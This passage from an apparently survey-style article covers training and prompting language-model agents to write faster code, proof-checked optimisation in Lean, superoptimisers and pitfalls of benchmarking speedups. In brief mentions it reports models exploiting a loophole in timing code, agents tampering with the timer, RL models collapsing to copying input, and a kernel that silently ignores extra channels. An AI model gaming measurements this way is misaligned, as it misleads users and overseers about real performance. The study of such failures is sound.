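| With scored examples in the prompt too | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 |

Training for correctness alone more than tripled the number of tasks the model made faster. Perhaps a model that can reliably write working GPU code can also carry out the optimisations it already knows. There were further gains with the speed reward, but, as in *LLM-VeriOpt*, the model also received extra training.

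The means are higher than the medians because a few tasks had very large speedups. The largest was 120, which alone adds almost 0.5 to the mean of 3.12. The researchers measured these speedups after closing a loophole in the timing code that the model had learned to exploit.

Li and colleagues also tested models with fixed weights that saw up to four earlier programs and their scores. The best of these, DeepSeek-R1, reached a mean of 1.41 and made 162 tasks faster. They conclude that updating the weights is necessary for the best results. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the models differ and the paper doesn't show that both approaches had the same number of attempts.

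### When the model learns to copy

When the task is to improve an existing program, the model can always return the program unchanged as a safe answer. Under a reward like *SuperCoder*'s, a copy always gets a reward of 1. A rewrite that works with probability p, and is s times faster when it works, gets p × s on average. If one rewrite in four works, the working ones need an average speedup of more than 4 before rewriting gives a higher average reward than copying.

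In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to speed up C++ competition programs. The reward was zero for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With both GRPO and RLOO, more than 98% of the programs soon passed the tests, but the average reward settled just below 1 because the models had learned to copy the program they were given. Even the best of 1,024 attempts had a speedup of 0.98 on average with GRPO and 0.96 with RLOO.

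The low starting rate helps explain this. The model wrote 16 programs for each task. If every task had the average rate of 2.1%, about 71% of these groups would contain no faster program, and the best answer in them would be a copy. Each update then makes copies more common and rewrites rarer, until there are no fast programs left to reward, even though the model's pass rate would look very good.

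The researchers' alternative, TailRL, gives more credit for results that few programs in the group achieve. In the group above, all four programs would share the credit for reaching a speedup of 1. C and D would share the credit for going from 1 to 2, and D alone would get it for going from 2 to 4. The model trained this way was wrong more often, but its average reward rose to 2.92, and its best of 1,024 attempts had an average speedup of 7.7. This makes it a much better model for search when a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

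*SuperCoder* used almost the same reward without collapsing. Its starting model passed the tests far more often and could already find good speedups within eight attempts, so training probably had enough fast programs to reinforce. *LLM-VeriOpt* removes the incentive to copy by giving copies zero reward, the same as wrong answers. But its low rate of copying can't be attributed to that rule, because the correctness stage had already reduced copies to 1.4%.

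### Do the gains carry over to new programs?

A trained model should write faster code on tasks it hasn't seen, but many of the test programs closely resemble the training ones. *LLM-VeriOpt* takes its training and test programs from the test suites of LLVM and gcc, and *SuperCoder* takes both from one collection of competition entries. *CUDA-L1* reports results on all 250 KernelBench tasks and doesn't describe any tasks kept out of training. Its programs also run fast on other GPUs, with a mean speedup of 3.85 on Nvidia's H100, but this doesn't show that the model can speed up new programs.

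Jing and colleagues used a harder test of 306 tasks from families that don't appear in training. Correctness on these tasks rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. They describe the transfer to a separate benchmark as modest.

Chambon and colleagues also used a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, to compare typical programs from CWM 32B trained for speed with those from the same model trained only for correctness. The speed-trained model's programs were faster in up to 83% of comparisons. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to write faster code in general, although both benchmarks consist of programming puzzles.

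What a model learns can also depend heavily on the form of the task. When Wei and colleagues gave their trained model only the C program, without gcc's assembly code, none of the programs it produced compiled. The model had learned to improve a compiler's output and couldn't write working assembly code without it.

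## How much speed can be gained when every change must be proved?

Tests are the only evidence that SuperCoder's fast assembly code is correct. A proof would cover every input, but an agent that needs one must give up any fast program it can't prove correct. Two older systems, neither of which uses a language model, limited this loss by leaving proof out of most of the search.

### STOKE: tests during the search, proof afterwards

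A superoptimiser looks for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as a given one. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, described STOKE, which works on short pieces of x86 code without loops. It makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two, and computes a cost for each candidate R against the original T:

**c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)**

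The first term measures how far R's results are from T's, and the second measures how slow R is. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost, STOKE keeps it with probability exp(−0.1 × increase), which is 37% for an increase of 10. The search can therefore pass through slower programs, and even wrong ones, on the way to better ones.

Proving every candidate correct would take too long. STOKE's solver can establish that two loop-free programs agree on all inputs, but it completed well under 100 checks a second on the paper's benchmarks, while the emulator ran almost 500,000 tests a second. Tests also give the search more information. A proof check returns only yes or no, but a test lets STOKE count the wrong bits in the output, so a candidate with 2 wrong bits scores better than one with 40. The solver runs only on candidates that pass every test. If it finds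 an input on which a candidate differs from the original program, that input becomes a new test.

Later superoptimisers still generate a candidate first and check it afterwards. *EPSO* (2025), for example, does this for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, using a solver for the check. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) gives this checking as one reason why superoptimisers require so much computation.

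STOKE also handles speed in two stages. During the search, it estimates each candidate's speed by adding up the typical delays of its instructions, because timing every candidate properly would slow the search too much. At the end, it runs the candidates whose estimates are within 20% of the best and returns the fastest.

One of the benchmarks was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE's version was 1.6 times as fast as gcc's at full optimisation, and slightly faster than expert assembly code. It used a single wide multiplication where gcc's version combined four smaller ones.

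An early version of STOKE rarely found code of this quality, because no series of small improvements leads to it from a compiler's output. Schkufza and colleagues therefore added a first phase that starts from random instructions and looks for any correct program, ignoring speed. The new algorithm came from this phase. A second phase then makes the results faster.

The first phase fails when a wrong program's output is almost right. Rounding a number up to the next power of two gives a result with a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, and the search gets stuck on it. STOKE was also limited on loops. When a loop walked through a linked list, STOKE could improve only the code inside the loop, and the result was slower than gcc's.

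### CryptOpt: only correct candidates

Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues avoided wrong candidates altogether in *CryptOpt* (2023). Their system speeds up arithmetic modulo large primes, on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends. An existing tool, Fiat Cryptography, generates proved code for this arithmetic. Its routines have replaced several unverified ones in BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, according to *Formalization of security* (2026).

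CryptOpt translates this proved code into assembly. It then moves an operation to another point where its inputs are ready, or swaps in a different instruction that does the same job. Neither change can affect the result. After each change, CryptOpt runs the old and new versions on the actual processor and builds on the new one unless it is slower. It tries 1,000 changes on each of 20 random starting versions, then another 180,000 on the fastest.

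Only the fastest candidate is proved correct, after the search ends. A checker, itself proved correct in Coq (now called Rocq), compares the final assembly with the code that CryptOpt started from. Each check took between 0.06 seconds and a little over five minutes, depending on the routine. For the slowest routine, checking all 200,000 candidates at that rate would have taken about two years.

Across nine sets of numbers and ten processors, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. Inside OpenSSL, it performed about as well as hand-written assembly. On two of the largest routines, it was slightly slower than GCC's. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that one small change among more than 500 instructions affects speed too little to measure, which would leave the search without guidance.

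When run on the same functions, STOKE produced a usable result for only one, and that was 73% slower than CryptOpt's. STOKE can discover a new algorithm, but only within a few dozen instructions. CryptOpt handles more than a thousand instructions by rearranging the algorithm it is given, and cannot discover a new one.

Both systems benefit from automatically found proofs, which are much easier to find for code without loops. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) reports equivalence proofs for 15 pairs of cryptographic routines, some with loops. The proofs took 19,000 lines.

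### Agents that write the proof themselves

Many searches for faster code still end without a proof of correctness. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for faster ways to compute on encrypted data, in which a programmer reviews the winning program. The paper calls automatic equivalence checking "currently an unsolved research problem". That may be true for the paper's own code, but coding agents can now write equivalence proofs in Lean for many ordinary functions.

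Ye and colleagues tested this on 189 short functions from Verina, a Lean benchmark. For each function, the agent (Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol) had to write a faster replacement and prove that it agrees with the original on every valid input. Lean checked the proof against an untouched copy of the original.

| | Basic functions | Advanced functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 108 | 81 | 189 |
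| Faster and proved | 93 | 63 | 156 |
| Geometric mean speedup | 1.959 | 1.716 | 1.851 |
| Median speedup | 1.109 | 1.163 | 1.117 |

The mean and median count the 33 functions without an improvement as a speedup of 1. The typical gain was small, about 12%. Of the 156 replacements, 71 were more than 1.25 times as fast as the original and 38 were more than twice as fast.

The three largest speedups, up to 128,292-fold, came from replacing a loop that adds up a series with a formula, just as n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. A couple of functions like these would push the ordinary average of all the speedups above 700. The geometric mean, which multiplies the speedups and takes the 189th root, is much less sensitive to them, but leaving out the largest speedup would still lower it from 1.85 to 1.74.

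In other cases the agent had to find a replacement that was both faster and provable:

| Function | Original | Replacement | What the proof needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Tries each whole number in turn | Calls a fast library function | The loop ends at the library's answer | 21.2 |
| Majority element | Counts every item, then looks for a count above half | Stops when one count passes half | Two different items can't both exceed half | 3.7 |
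| nth "ugly number" | Builds a list | Takes the same steps with an array | The array and the list always hold the same items | 124.9 |

The original programs leave a lot of room for improvement because they were written to be correct and mostly use lists. Production code that is already tuned would probably gain less.

The second experiment used 17 complete applications. Few real programs exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues first had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. They used tests to compare each translation with its original. An agent then chose functions to speed up and proved each replacement equal to the translated function. It produced 92 replacements, all faster, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.864, a median of 1.402 and a maximum of 18.53, but the applications as a whole sped up much less.

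Many of these replacements remove repeated work. Cheat, a command-line tool for looking up notes, cleaned up the user's search tags for every note it examined. Cleaning them once made the function 5.45 times as fast. Another function in Cheat dropped notes with duplicate titles by searching its whole result list before adding each item. The replacement goes through the notes backwards and keeps track of the titles already found, which makes it 1.46 times as fast. When two notes share a title, the original keeps the last one, and the proof had to show that the replacement does too. A programmer rewriting the function by hand could easily get this wrong.

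Proofs can also make later proofs easier. In Gron, a tool for reading JSON files, the agent sped up a check on names by reading the text in place instead of copying it into a list. The proof reused facts about characters that the agent had already proved for an earlier replacement.

However, the move to Lean lost far more speed than the agent recovered. Only 15 of the 92 optimised functions were faster than the same operation in the original language, and 12 had been faster before the agent changed anything. The median optimised function ran at about a fifth of the original's speed. In most cases, someone who wanted the fastest program and didn't need a proof would have done better to keep the original.

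### How one rewrite became provable

The longest-increasing-subsequence problem shows how a proof can depend on finding the right intermediate claim. Given a list of numbers, the function must find the length of the longest increasing sequence left after deleting zero or more items. For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the answer is 3, because deleting the 5 leaves 2, 3, 4.

The original function tries both taking and skipping each number in the list. It can take a number only if that number is larger than the last one taken. On an increasing list, each additional number doubles the work, so a list of 20 numbers leads to about a million branches.

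The agent's replacement starts at the end of the list and records the longest run that begins with each number:

| Number | Longest run starting there | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

To fill in the last row, the function finds the longest recorded run that starts with a number above 2. That run has length 2, so the function adds one and records 3. The largest length in the table is the answer. The number of steps now grows with the square of the list's length instead of doubling with each added number. On the benchmark's 261 inputs, total time fell from 1.424 seconds to about 0.0003 seconds, a 4,468-fold speedup.

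The two functions are hard to compare because the original tracks the last number taken, while the table stores a result for each position. A natural first attempt is induction, which means proving that if the two functions agree on a list, they also agree on that list with a number added to the front.

This attempt fails. Suppose the two functions agree on 5, 3, 4, and we add a 2 to the front. If the original function includes the 2, it has to find the longest run in 5, 3, 4 using only numbers above 2. The assumption covers 5, 3, 4 without that restriction, so it doesn't apply.

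The agent solved this by proving a more general claim:

**query(table(L), prev) = helper(L, prev), for every list L and every prev**

Here *helper* is the recursive part of the original, and *prev* is the last number taken, or "none" at the start. The query finds the longest run in the table that starts with a number above *prev*. Because the claim holds for every *prev*, the assumption now covers both branches. If the original takes the 2, the proof uses *prev* = 2, and if it skips the 2, *prev* stays the same. The result the agent needed is the case where *prev* is "none".

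### What a failed proof means

An agent that tried only the first, narrower claim would have got stuck without knowing that its program was correct.

*Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) notes that program equivalence is undecidable in general, so no method can remove this uncertainty in every case. STOKE's solver can settle many cases because loop-free code is so restricted. When the solver rejects a candidate, it can give an input that proves the candidate wrong, whereas an unfinished Lean proof gives no such input.

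The agent can still gather evidence by running both programs on random inputs, which takes little time. A single mismatch in their outputs shows that the replacement is wrong. If the outputs match on thousands of inputs, the agent has more reason to continue with the proof.

An agent could also ask a language model whether the two programs are equivalent. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a loop that draws the Mandelbrot set and an optimised version of that loop. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged them equivalent in all three attempts each. Their explanations looked plausible, but it was hard to tell whether the claims added up to a proof. Such an opinion might help an agent decide whether to spend another hour on the proof, but it isn't enough to justify accepting the program.

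When a checker does explain its rejections, agents can use the explanation to repair the program, but the repaired program isn't necessarily fast. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a model to imitate Wyvern, a hand-written optimiser that delays computing a value until the program needs it. Alive2, the checker used in LLM-VeriOpt, examined every rewrite, and after each failure the model received a diagnosis and tried again. The researchers observed no changes in program behaviour, but the model's code matched or beat Wyvern's speed on only 9.8% of benchmarks.

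### Fast code for some inputs, correct code for all

A program can be much faster if it needs to handle only one kind of input. A proof of full equality seems to rule this out, but Ye and colleagues describe a way around it, called a guarded replacement. The agent writes a specialised function g, along with a test P that recognises the inputs it can handle. It then proves that g agrees with the original f on those inputs:

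**for every x, if P(x) then f(x) = g(x)**

The replacement h runs the test and picks a function accordingly:

**h(x) = g(x) if P(x), and f(x) otherwise**

h equals f because the proof shows that g gives the right answer when P(x) is true, and h runs the original when P(x) is false.

Suppose f counts the different items in a list by comparing each item with all earlier ones. For 1,000 different items, this takes about 500,000 comparisons. In a sorted list, equal items are next to each other, so g needs only about 1,000. Checking whether the list is sorted takes up to another 1,000. If 90% of lists are sorted, h averages at most

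1,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 51,900 comparisons

and is almost ten times as fast as f. If no lists are sorted, h is up to 0.2% slower than f, because it runs the check for nothing. The guard is worthwhile when the time it takes is less than the share of suitable inputs multiplied by the time saved on each. If the rest of the program guarantees that every list is sorted, the agent can leave out both the check and f, and the same proof still applies.

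One of the 92 application replacements works similarly. A function in Code Minimap, a tool written in Rust, computes powers of ten in a loop. The agent added a line that returns immediately when the exponent is zero, which made the function 9.29 times as fast on a benchmark that included such inputs.

The agent had to guess that zero would be common, because Ye and colleagues withheld the inputs they used to measure speed. Withholding them shows whether the replacements are faster in general, rather than only on the benchmark. But it also means their study doesn't test the effect of performance feedback. It doesn't compare agents with and without timings, and an agent that knew the workload could have chosen its guards with much more confidence.

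Measurements determined which functions got a second attempt. After the first round, 135 functions had a faster replacement. Ye and colleagues started a fresh attempt on the other 54 under the same conditions, and 21 of those succeeded. In those 21 cases, the timings prompted another try but gave the agent no information about what to change.

### Should an agent time its programs first or prove them first?

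An agent with several promising rewrites has to decide which to spend its proof effort on. Suppose it has eight candidates, each of which takes 0.1 hours to time and 5 hours to prove, and only two are faster than the original. If all eight are provable, the order makes a large difference:

| Order | Timing | Proving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove all eight, then time them | 0.8 hours | 40 hours | 40.8 hours |
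| Time all eight, then prove the two fast ones | 0.8 hours | 10 hours | 10.8 hours |

If the agent needs only the fastest program, it can prove that one and finish in 5.8 hours.

The fast candidates may also be the hardest to prove. If each of the two has an even chance of being proved, independently of the other, there is a one-in-four chance that the agent spends 10.8 hours and proves neither. Proving all eight candidates first wouldn't help, because proofs of the six slow programs don't give the agent a fast one. The agent might do better to look for a ninth candidate that is a little slower than the best two but much easier to prove.

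More generally, let t be the time needed to measure one candidate and p the time for one proof attempt, successful or not. Let s be the share of candidates that are fast and q the share that are provable. With n candidates, the two orders cost:

- **Timing first:** n × (t + s × p)
- **Proving first:** n × (p + q × t)

Timing first takes less time when (1 − q) × t is less than (1 − s) × p, where t and p are the times needed to benchmark and to prove a candidate, s is the fraction that pass the benchmark, and q is the fraction that pass the proof. This is usually true when an agent has to write long proofs, but not when the check is automatic and the benchmark is slow. For example, if a solver takes a minute, a benchmark takes an hour, and half of the candidates fail the check, it is faster to run the solver first. ComPilot also checks first, with a compiler that rejects illegal loop transformations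 before anything runs.

These formulas count the work of each proof separately, which is often wrong. The Gron example shows that one proof can supply lemmas for the next. A proof attempt can also change the program, as it did in IDS, which benchmarks its designs before their proofs are finished.

Another option is to prove each change as it is made. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* describes this approach for a cryptographic routine optimised in several stages. Each stage is proved equivalent to the previous one, and together these proofs link the final version to the original. Each proof is easier because it covers a smaller change, but some of the proof work is wasted if a later stage replaces an earlier one.

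Ye and colleagues suggest comparing all of these approaches with the same time and token budgets. Throughout each run, they would record the speed of the fastest program proved so far, which would show how soon an approach produces something useful and whether further search improves it.

### Checking at run time what nobody has proved

Some fast programs will remain unproved whatever the order. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to rewrite loops so that one instruction processes several items. The rewritten loops were between 1.1 and 9.4 times as fast as the output of leading compilers, but Alive2 could verify only 38.2% of them. A compiler that requires a proof would have to discard the rest, including any that are correct.

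A chain of verification steps keeps some of these loops by checking them while the program runs. It starts with checks that take little compute, such as whether the code has valid syntax and whether its results match the original's on sample runs. Alive2 then tries to prove that code that passes is equivalent to the original. If the proof fails, the compiler inserts runtime checks into the finished program. On 151 test loops, a prototype in LLVM increased the coverage of vectorised loops by 13.9% over LLVM's own vectoriser and by 10.6% over GCC's.

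Run-time checks take time whenever the loop runs, whereas a finished proof adds no run time. The prototype reduces this overhead by running checks in parallel and in batches. The checks could still easily cancel the gain from a loop that is only 1.1 times as fast as the original.

A guarded replacement also runs a check each time, but its guard tests only the input, and a proof already shows that the fast function is correct for every input that passes. In the chain of verification, nobody has proved the fast loop correct for any group of inputs, so the check has to catch wrong behaviour as it happens. This allows the program to use code that is too hard to prove correct, but the check adds work to every run.

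### The comparison that nobody has run

None of these results show how much faster the programs could have been without the proof requirement. Ye and colleagues count only the replacements that Lean accepted, so their figures leave out faster programs that the agent couldn't prove correct or never tried because the proof looked too difficult.

They propose comparing two groups of agents that have the same functions, model and budget, where one group must prove its replacements correct and the other only has to pass tests. The record of attempts would matter as much as the final speeds, because it would show whether the agents that need proofs avoid certain kinds of change, such as new algorithms, from the start.

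If the agents without proofs produced faster programs, some of those programs might be wrong on inputs that the tests missed. Researchers would then have to try to prove each faster program correct, or find an input on which it fails, with a much larger budget than the agents had. Only a program that proved correct would show that the proof requirement had led to slower programs, since the extra speed of a wrong program was never available to a correct one.

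Agents that write proofs also have less time for new ideas. To separate this effect from a deliberate preference for easy proofs, the experiment could add a third group that only has to pass tests but gets a smaller budget, equal to what the first group spent on writing programs.

Running each group with and without timings would test the effect of performance feedback. Timings might make more difference to agents that need proofs, by steering them away from programs that are easy to prove but slow. They might instead make less difference if the agents can prove only one or two candidates and choose the easiest to prove, regardless of speed.

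## How far can a measured speedup be trusted?

An agent with performance feedback gets a less reliable signal about speed than about correctness. If Lean accepts a proof once, it will accept the same proof on another day or another computer. But a program's running time changes from run to run because other programs compete for the processor, and each measurement applies to only one machine and one workload.

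In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, the paper that introduced PIE, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tested how noisy timing can be by measuring 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a tool for precise benchmarking. Every speedup should have been 1. The average was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs reached 1.91. An agent relying on such a result would treat an unchanged program as nearly twice as fast.

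Averaging ratios can produce part of that 1.12. If a program takes 1 second in one run and 2 seconds in another, the speedup is either 2 or 0.5, depending on which run counts as the old program. These average 1.25, although the program hasn't changed. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, but it can't correct a single misleading pair of timings.

The method of timing also matters. *FasterPy* (2025) reports that speed rankings from PIE's original benchmarking program varied almost at random from one run to the next. A revised version, which records the time immediately before and after the code under test, gave much more consistent rankings.

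Noise matters little when the speedups are large. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed 740 expert patches from three benchmarks, running each patch three times on each of four kinds of cloud machine. Deng and colleagues used one of these benchmarks, GSO, to test PerfAgent.

| Benchmark | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays | Patches faster than the original in all 12 replays |
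|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.2% | 3.8 percentage points | 91 of 102 |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.0% | 2.4 percentage points | 470 of 498 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.4 percentage points | 48 of 140 |

When Chen and colleagues applied each benchmark's own rule for a valid speedup, only 39 patches from GSO, 411 from SWE-fficiency and 11 from SWE-Perf passed in every replay. SWE-Perf did worst even though it had the least noise, because its gains are close to zero. It times each project's ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the improved code.

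### Why the winner looks faster than it is

Picking the fastest of many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs that all take exactly 100 milliseconds, and the harness times each one once, with a random error of about 5%. The harness keeps the program with the lowest measured time, which will be about 91 milliseconds on average, so that program will seem to take 9% less time than it does.

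With normally distributed errors, the lowest of 20 measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, and 1.87 × 5% is about 9%. The apparent saving grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally fast candidates, each timed once | Average distance of the best from the mean, in standard deviations | Apparent saving with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 9% |
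| 20 | 1.87 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |

If the harness times the winner again, the new time is as likely to be above 100 milliseconds as below it, so the false gain disappears on average. One new timing still has an error of about 5%, so it's better to average several.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the more realistic case where some candidates really are better. If s is the standard deviation of the true differences between candidates and e is that of the independent measurement errors, then the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

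**s² / (s² + e²)**

If the true differences between programs and the timing noise are both 5%, only half of the measured lead is real. If the true differences are 20% and the noise is still 5%, about 94% of the lead is real. Rough timings are therefore usually enough for an agent choosing between a quadratic algorithm and a much faster one, but not for an agent making small adjustments.

Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a version if it scores better on a set of questions. Their experiments measured accuracy instead of speed. The final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

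These errors can also send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose a change makes a program 5% slower, and the comparison with the old version has a standard error of 5%. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and the agent may then build on it.

A lucky timing can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the best program so far really takes 100 milliseconds, but the harness has recorded 91. If the agent now writes one that takes 95, with 5% noise it has only about a 20% chance of being timed below 91. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they didn't isolate it as the cause. A harness can avoid it by timing the current best program again whenever it tests a new one.

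Language models can misjudge when to measure again. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 measurements each to find the best protein variant in a simulation with about 7% noise. In the main simulation, three models spent 75 to 94% of their measurements on variants they had already tested, and so explored too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% on re-tests and often picked a variant it had measured once. Re-testing its leading candidates at the end recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong variant.

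A fixed rule that used 24% of its budget for re-tests picked better variants than all five models, though the researchers had tuned that share after the runs. On two sets of real protein data, the best fixed rule used no more than 1% for re-tests. The right share depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between candidates.

### How to time two programs

Several of the benchmarks use parts of the following procedure:

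1. Run both programs a few times without recording anything. Early runs are often slower because the code and data aren't yet in the processor's fast memory. For GPU code, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials.
2. Keep the machine as steady as possible. Ye and colleagues pin their programs to one processor core, which stops the operating system from moving them around. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) describes a similar setup, with a separate group of cores for each test. Lin and colleagues fix the GPU's clock speed and clear its cache before every timed run.
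3. Time the old and new programs in pairs, and alternate which one goes first. If the machine gradually slows down as it heats up, always running the new program second would make it look worse. Ye and colleagues run nine such pairs and compare the medians.
4. Accept a gain only if it is clearly larger than the noise. *SWE-fficiency* includes a task only if the expert's patch saves more than two standard deviations of the new running time.
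5. Time the winner and the original again, and report only these new measurements.
6. Repeat the comparison on inputs that the agent has never seen.

On shared cloud machines, running two programs at the same time can give a more accurate comparison than running them in turn, because interference from other users affects both programs together. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) found this approach significantly more accurate on a range of standard workloads. The programs also compete with each other for resources, but the paper found this effect to be small or limited.

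Step 5 corrects for lucky timings, but not for a program tuned to the benchmark's inputs, which runs fast on them every time. Step 6 addresses this tuning. In *Accelerate Bench*, agents can test their programs on a few public inputs, typically two, but the final score also uses private inputs, which are often larger. A change that helps only on small inputs therefore earns less.

Liu and colleagues also checked their procedure by scoring the unmodified program for each of the 32 tasks. The apparent speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. The procedure is accurate on average, but a single result a few percent above 1 could still be noise.

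Timing each program nine times and averaging the results cuts the random error to a third. Among 20 equally fast programs, this lowers the false gain from about 9% to 3%, but it takes 180 runs. The harness could instead time all 20 once, time the fastest five another nine times each, and then give the winner nine final runs, for a total of 74. Even 74 runs are too many when each one takes an hour, as in Arbor.

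Shypula and colleagues removed measurement noise by running programs in gem5, a simulator that calculates how long a particular processor would take to run them. The same program always gets the same time. However, a program that is faster in the simulator may not be faster on a real processor, and repeating the simulation won't reveal the difference.

All of these methods assume that the timer itself is honest, and some agents have written programs that tamper with it.

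### When a faster function hardly helps

An accurate timing can mislead if it covers only part of a program. In the Lean study, the 92 proved replacements had a geometric mean speedup of 1.864 when Ye and colleagues timed each function alone. When they timed the complete applications in 51 typical uses, the geometric mean speedup was only 1.120, and four of the uses were no faster.

Amdahl's law explains why such a drop is normal. If a function takes a share p of the original running time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then

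**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

Suppose an application takes 100 milliseconds and spends 23 of them in one function. Making that function 1.864 times as fast reduces those 23 milliseconds to about 12.3. The other 77 don't change, so the total is 89.3 milliseconds and the overall speedup is 1.12. The 23% is an illustration chosen to match the result. The real applications had several replaced functions, each with its own share of the running time.

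| Share of running time in the function | Overall speedup if the function is 1.864 times as fast | Overall speedup if the function takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 23% | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 10 |

The last column shows the most an agent can gain from one function. The largest speedup among the 92 replacements was 18.53. If that function took 1% of the application's running time, replacing it would save less than 1% of the total. A speedup of only 1.2 in a function that takes half the time would save about 8%. An agent that sees only function timings might choose the wrong function, and proving the replacement correct would take effort either way. Profiling the whole application first would help to avoid this.

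Real systems can do worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because speeding up one part can slow down another. In one of Prakriya and colleagues' Arbor runs, the agent made a kernel in the attention calculation twice as fast with the same results. The new version skipped columns of numbers that couldn't affect the next stage, which picks out the highest scores, but that stage had been tuned for the wider set of columns. One long request could also force its whole group onto a slow path. With realistic traffic, the system's throughput fell by 38%.

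In another case, the agent optimized a component that took 13.5% of the running time, making it 1.26 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts an overall gain of about 2.9%, but the measured gain was 1.5%. With the faster component, the server's scheduler processed fewer requests together, which increased the processing time per request.

Two useful changes can also conflict. In Prakriya and colleagues' tests of model training, a standard setting that moves data while the GPU is calculating increased throughput by 5% in one configuration. In another, which already used a merged kernel, the same setting reduced throughput by 35% because the data transfers and the kernel competed for memory bandwidth.

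An agent can optimise code that the application never runs. In *Accelerate Bench*, one agent improved a matrix multiplication routine, then discovered that the application's executable file hadn't changed because the application called a different routine. The agent then moved the improvement to that routine. Timing the first routine alone could have shown a large speedup that users of the application would not get.

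### Faster than what, and on which machine?

A speedup also depends on the program used for comparison. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPU kernels written by GPT-5.5 against PyTorch, the standard library for machine learning. With the usual settings, the kernels were 1.43 times as fast on average. The researchers then switched on a faster but slightly less precise PyTorch mode for matrix multiplication and excluded kernels that failed additional tests. The average fell to 0.88, so the remaining kernels were on average slower than PyTorch with that one setting changed.

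A large speedup may reflect a slow baseline more than a fast program. Lin and colleagues compared GPU programs with both a simple PyTorch version and an estimate of the fastest time the hardware allows. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10. A program could be 10 times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than 10 times as long as the estimated limit.

A speedup measured on one machine often doesn't carry over to another. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tested the same correct kernels on several GPUs. For a typical kernel, the speedup on the best GPU was 2.15 times that on the worst, and in one case it was 21.4 times. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of the kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20. Software can also affect the result. In *GPU Goldmines* (2026), kernels tuned for one web browser averaged only 70% of the best possible performance in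 another browser on the same device.

Even on one machine, settings can determine whether a program measures as faster or slower than its baseline. Liu and colleagues ran the same version of the molecular simulator GROMACS with four combinations of build and runtime settings. Its output was correct each time, but the speedup ranged from 0.29 to 2.12. With one type of processor instruction, the program was 2.12 times as fast as the baseline with four threads and 0.71 times as fast with one thread.

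Specialisation can still be justified. A company that runs one program on thousands of identical machines has good reason to tune the program for them. The user needs to know which assumptions the program relies on, and the program must still be correct for every input it may receive.

GPU kernels often depend on knowing the size of their inputs. In one *KernelBench-Verified* task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that always runs 64 times because the data had 64 channels. The fixed number lets the compiler write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider it legitimate to rely on a fixed input size, but not to assume that all input numbers are positive because the test inputs were.

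The 64-step kernel silently ignores any channels after the 64th, and both language models that reviewed it called it a hack. It is correct if the specification fixes the number of channels at 64. If other numbers are allowed, the program needs a guard like the ones Ye and colleagues describe, which sends other sizes to the original code.

### Memory and slow requests

A faster program can be worse in other ways, such as memory use. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. The kernels saved memory on 82% of the tasks with a single operation, but on only 36% of those with a complete model. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may not run at all when other work shares the GPU.

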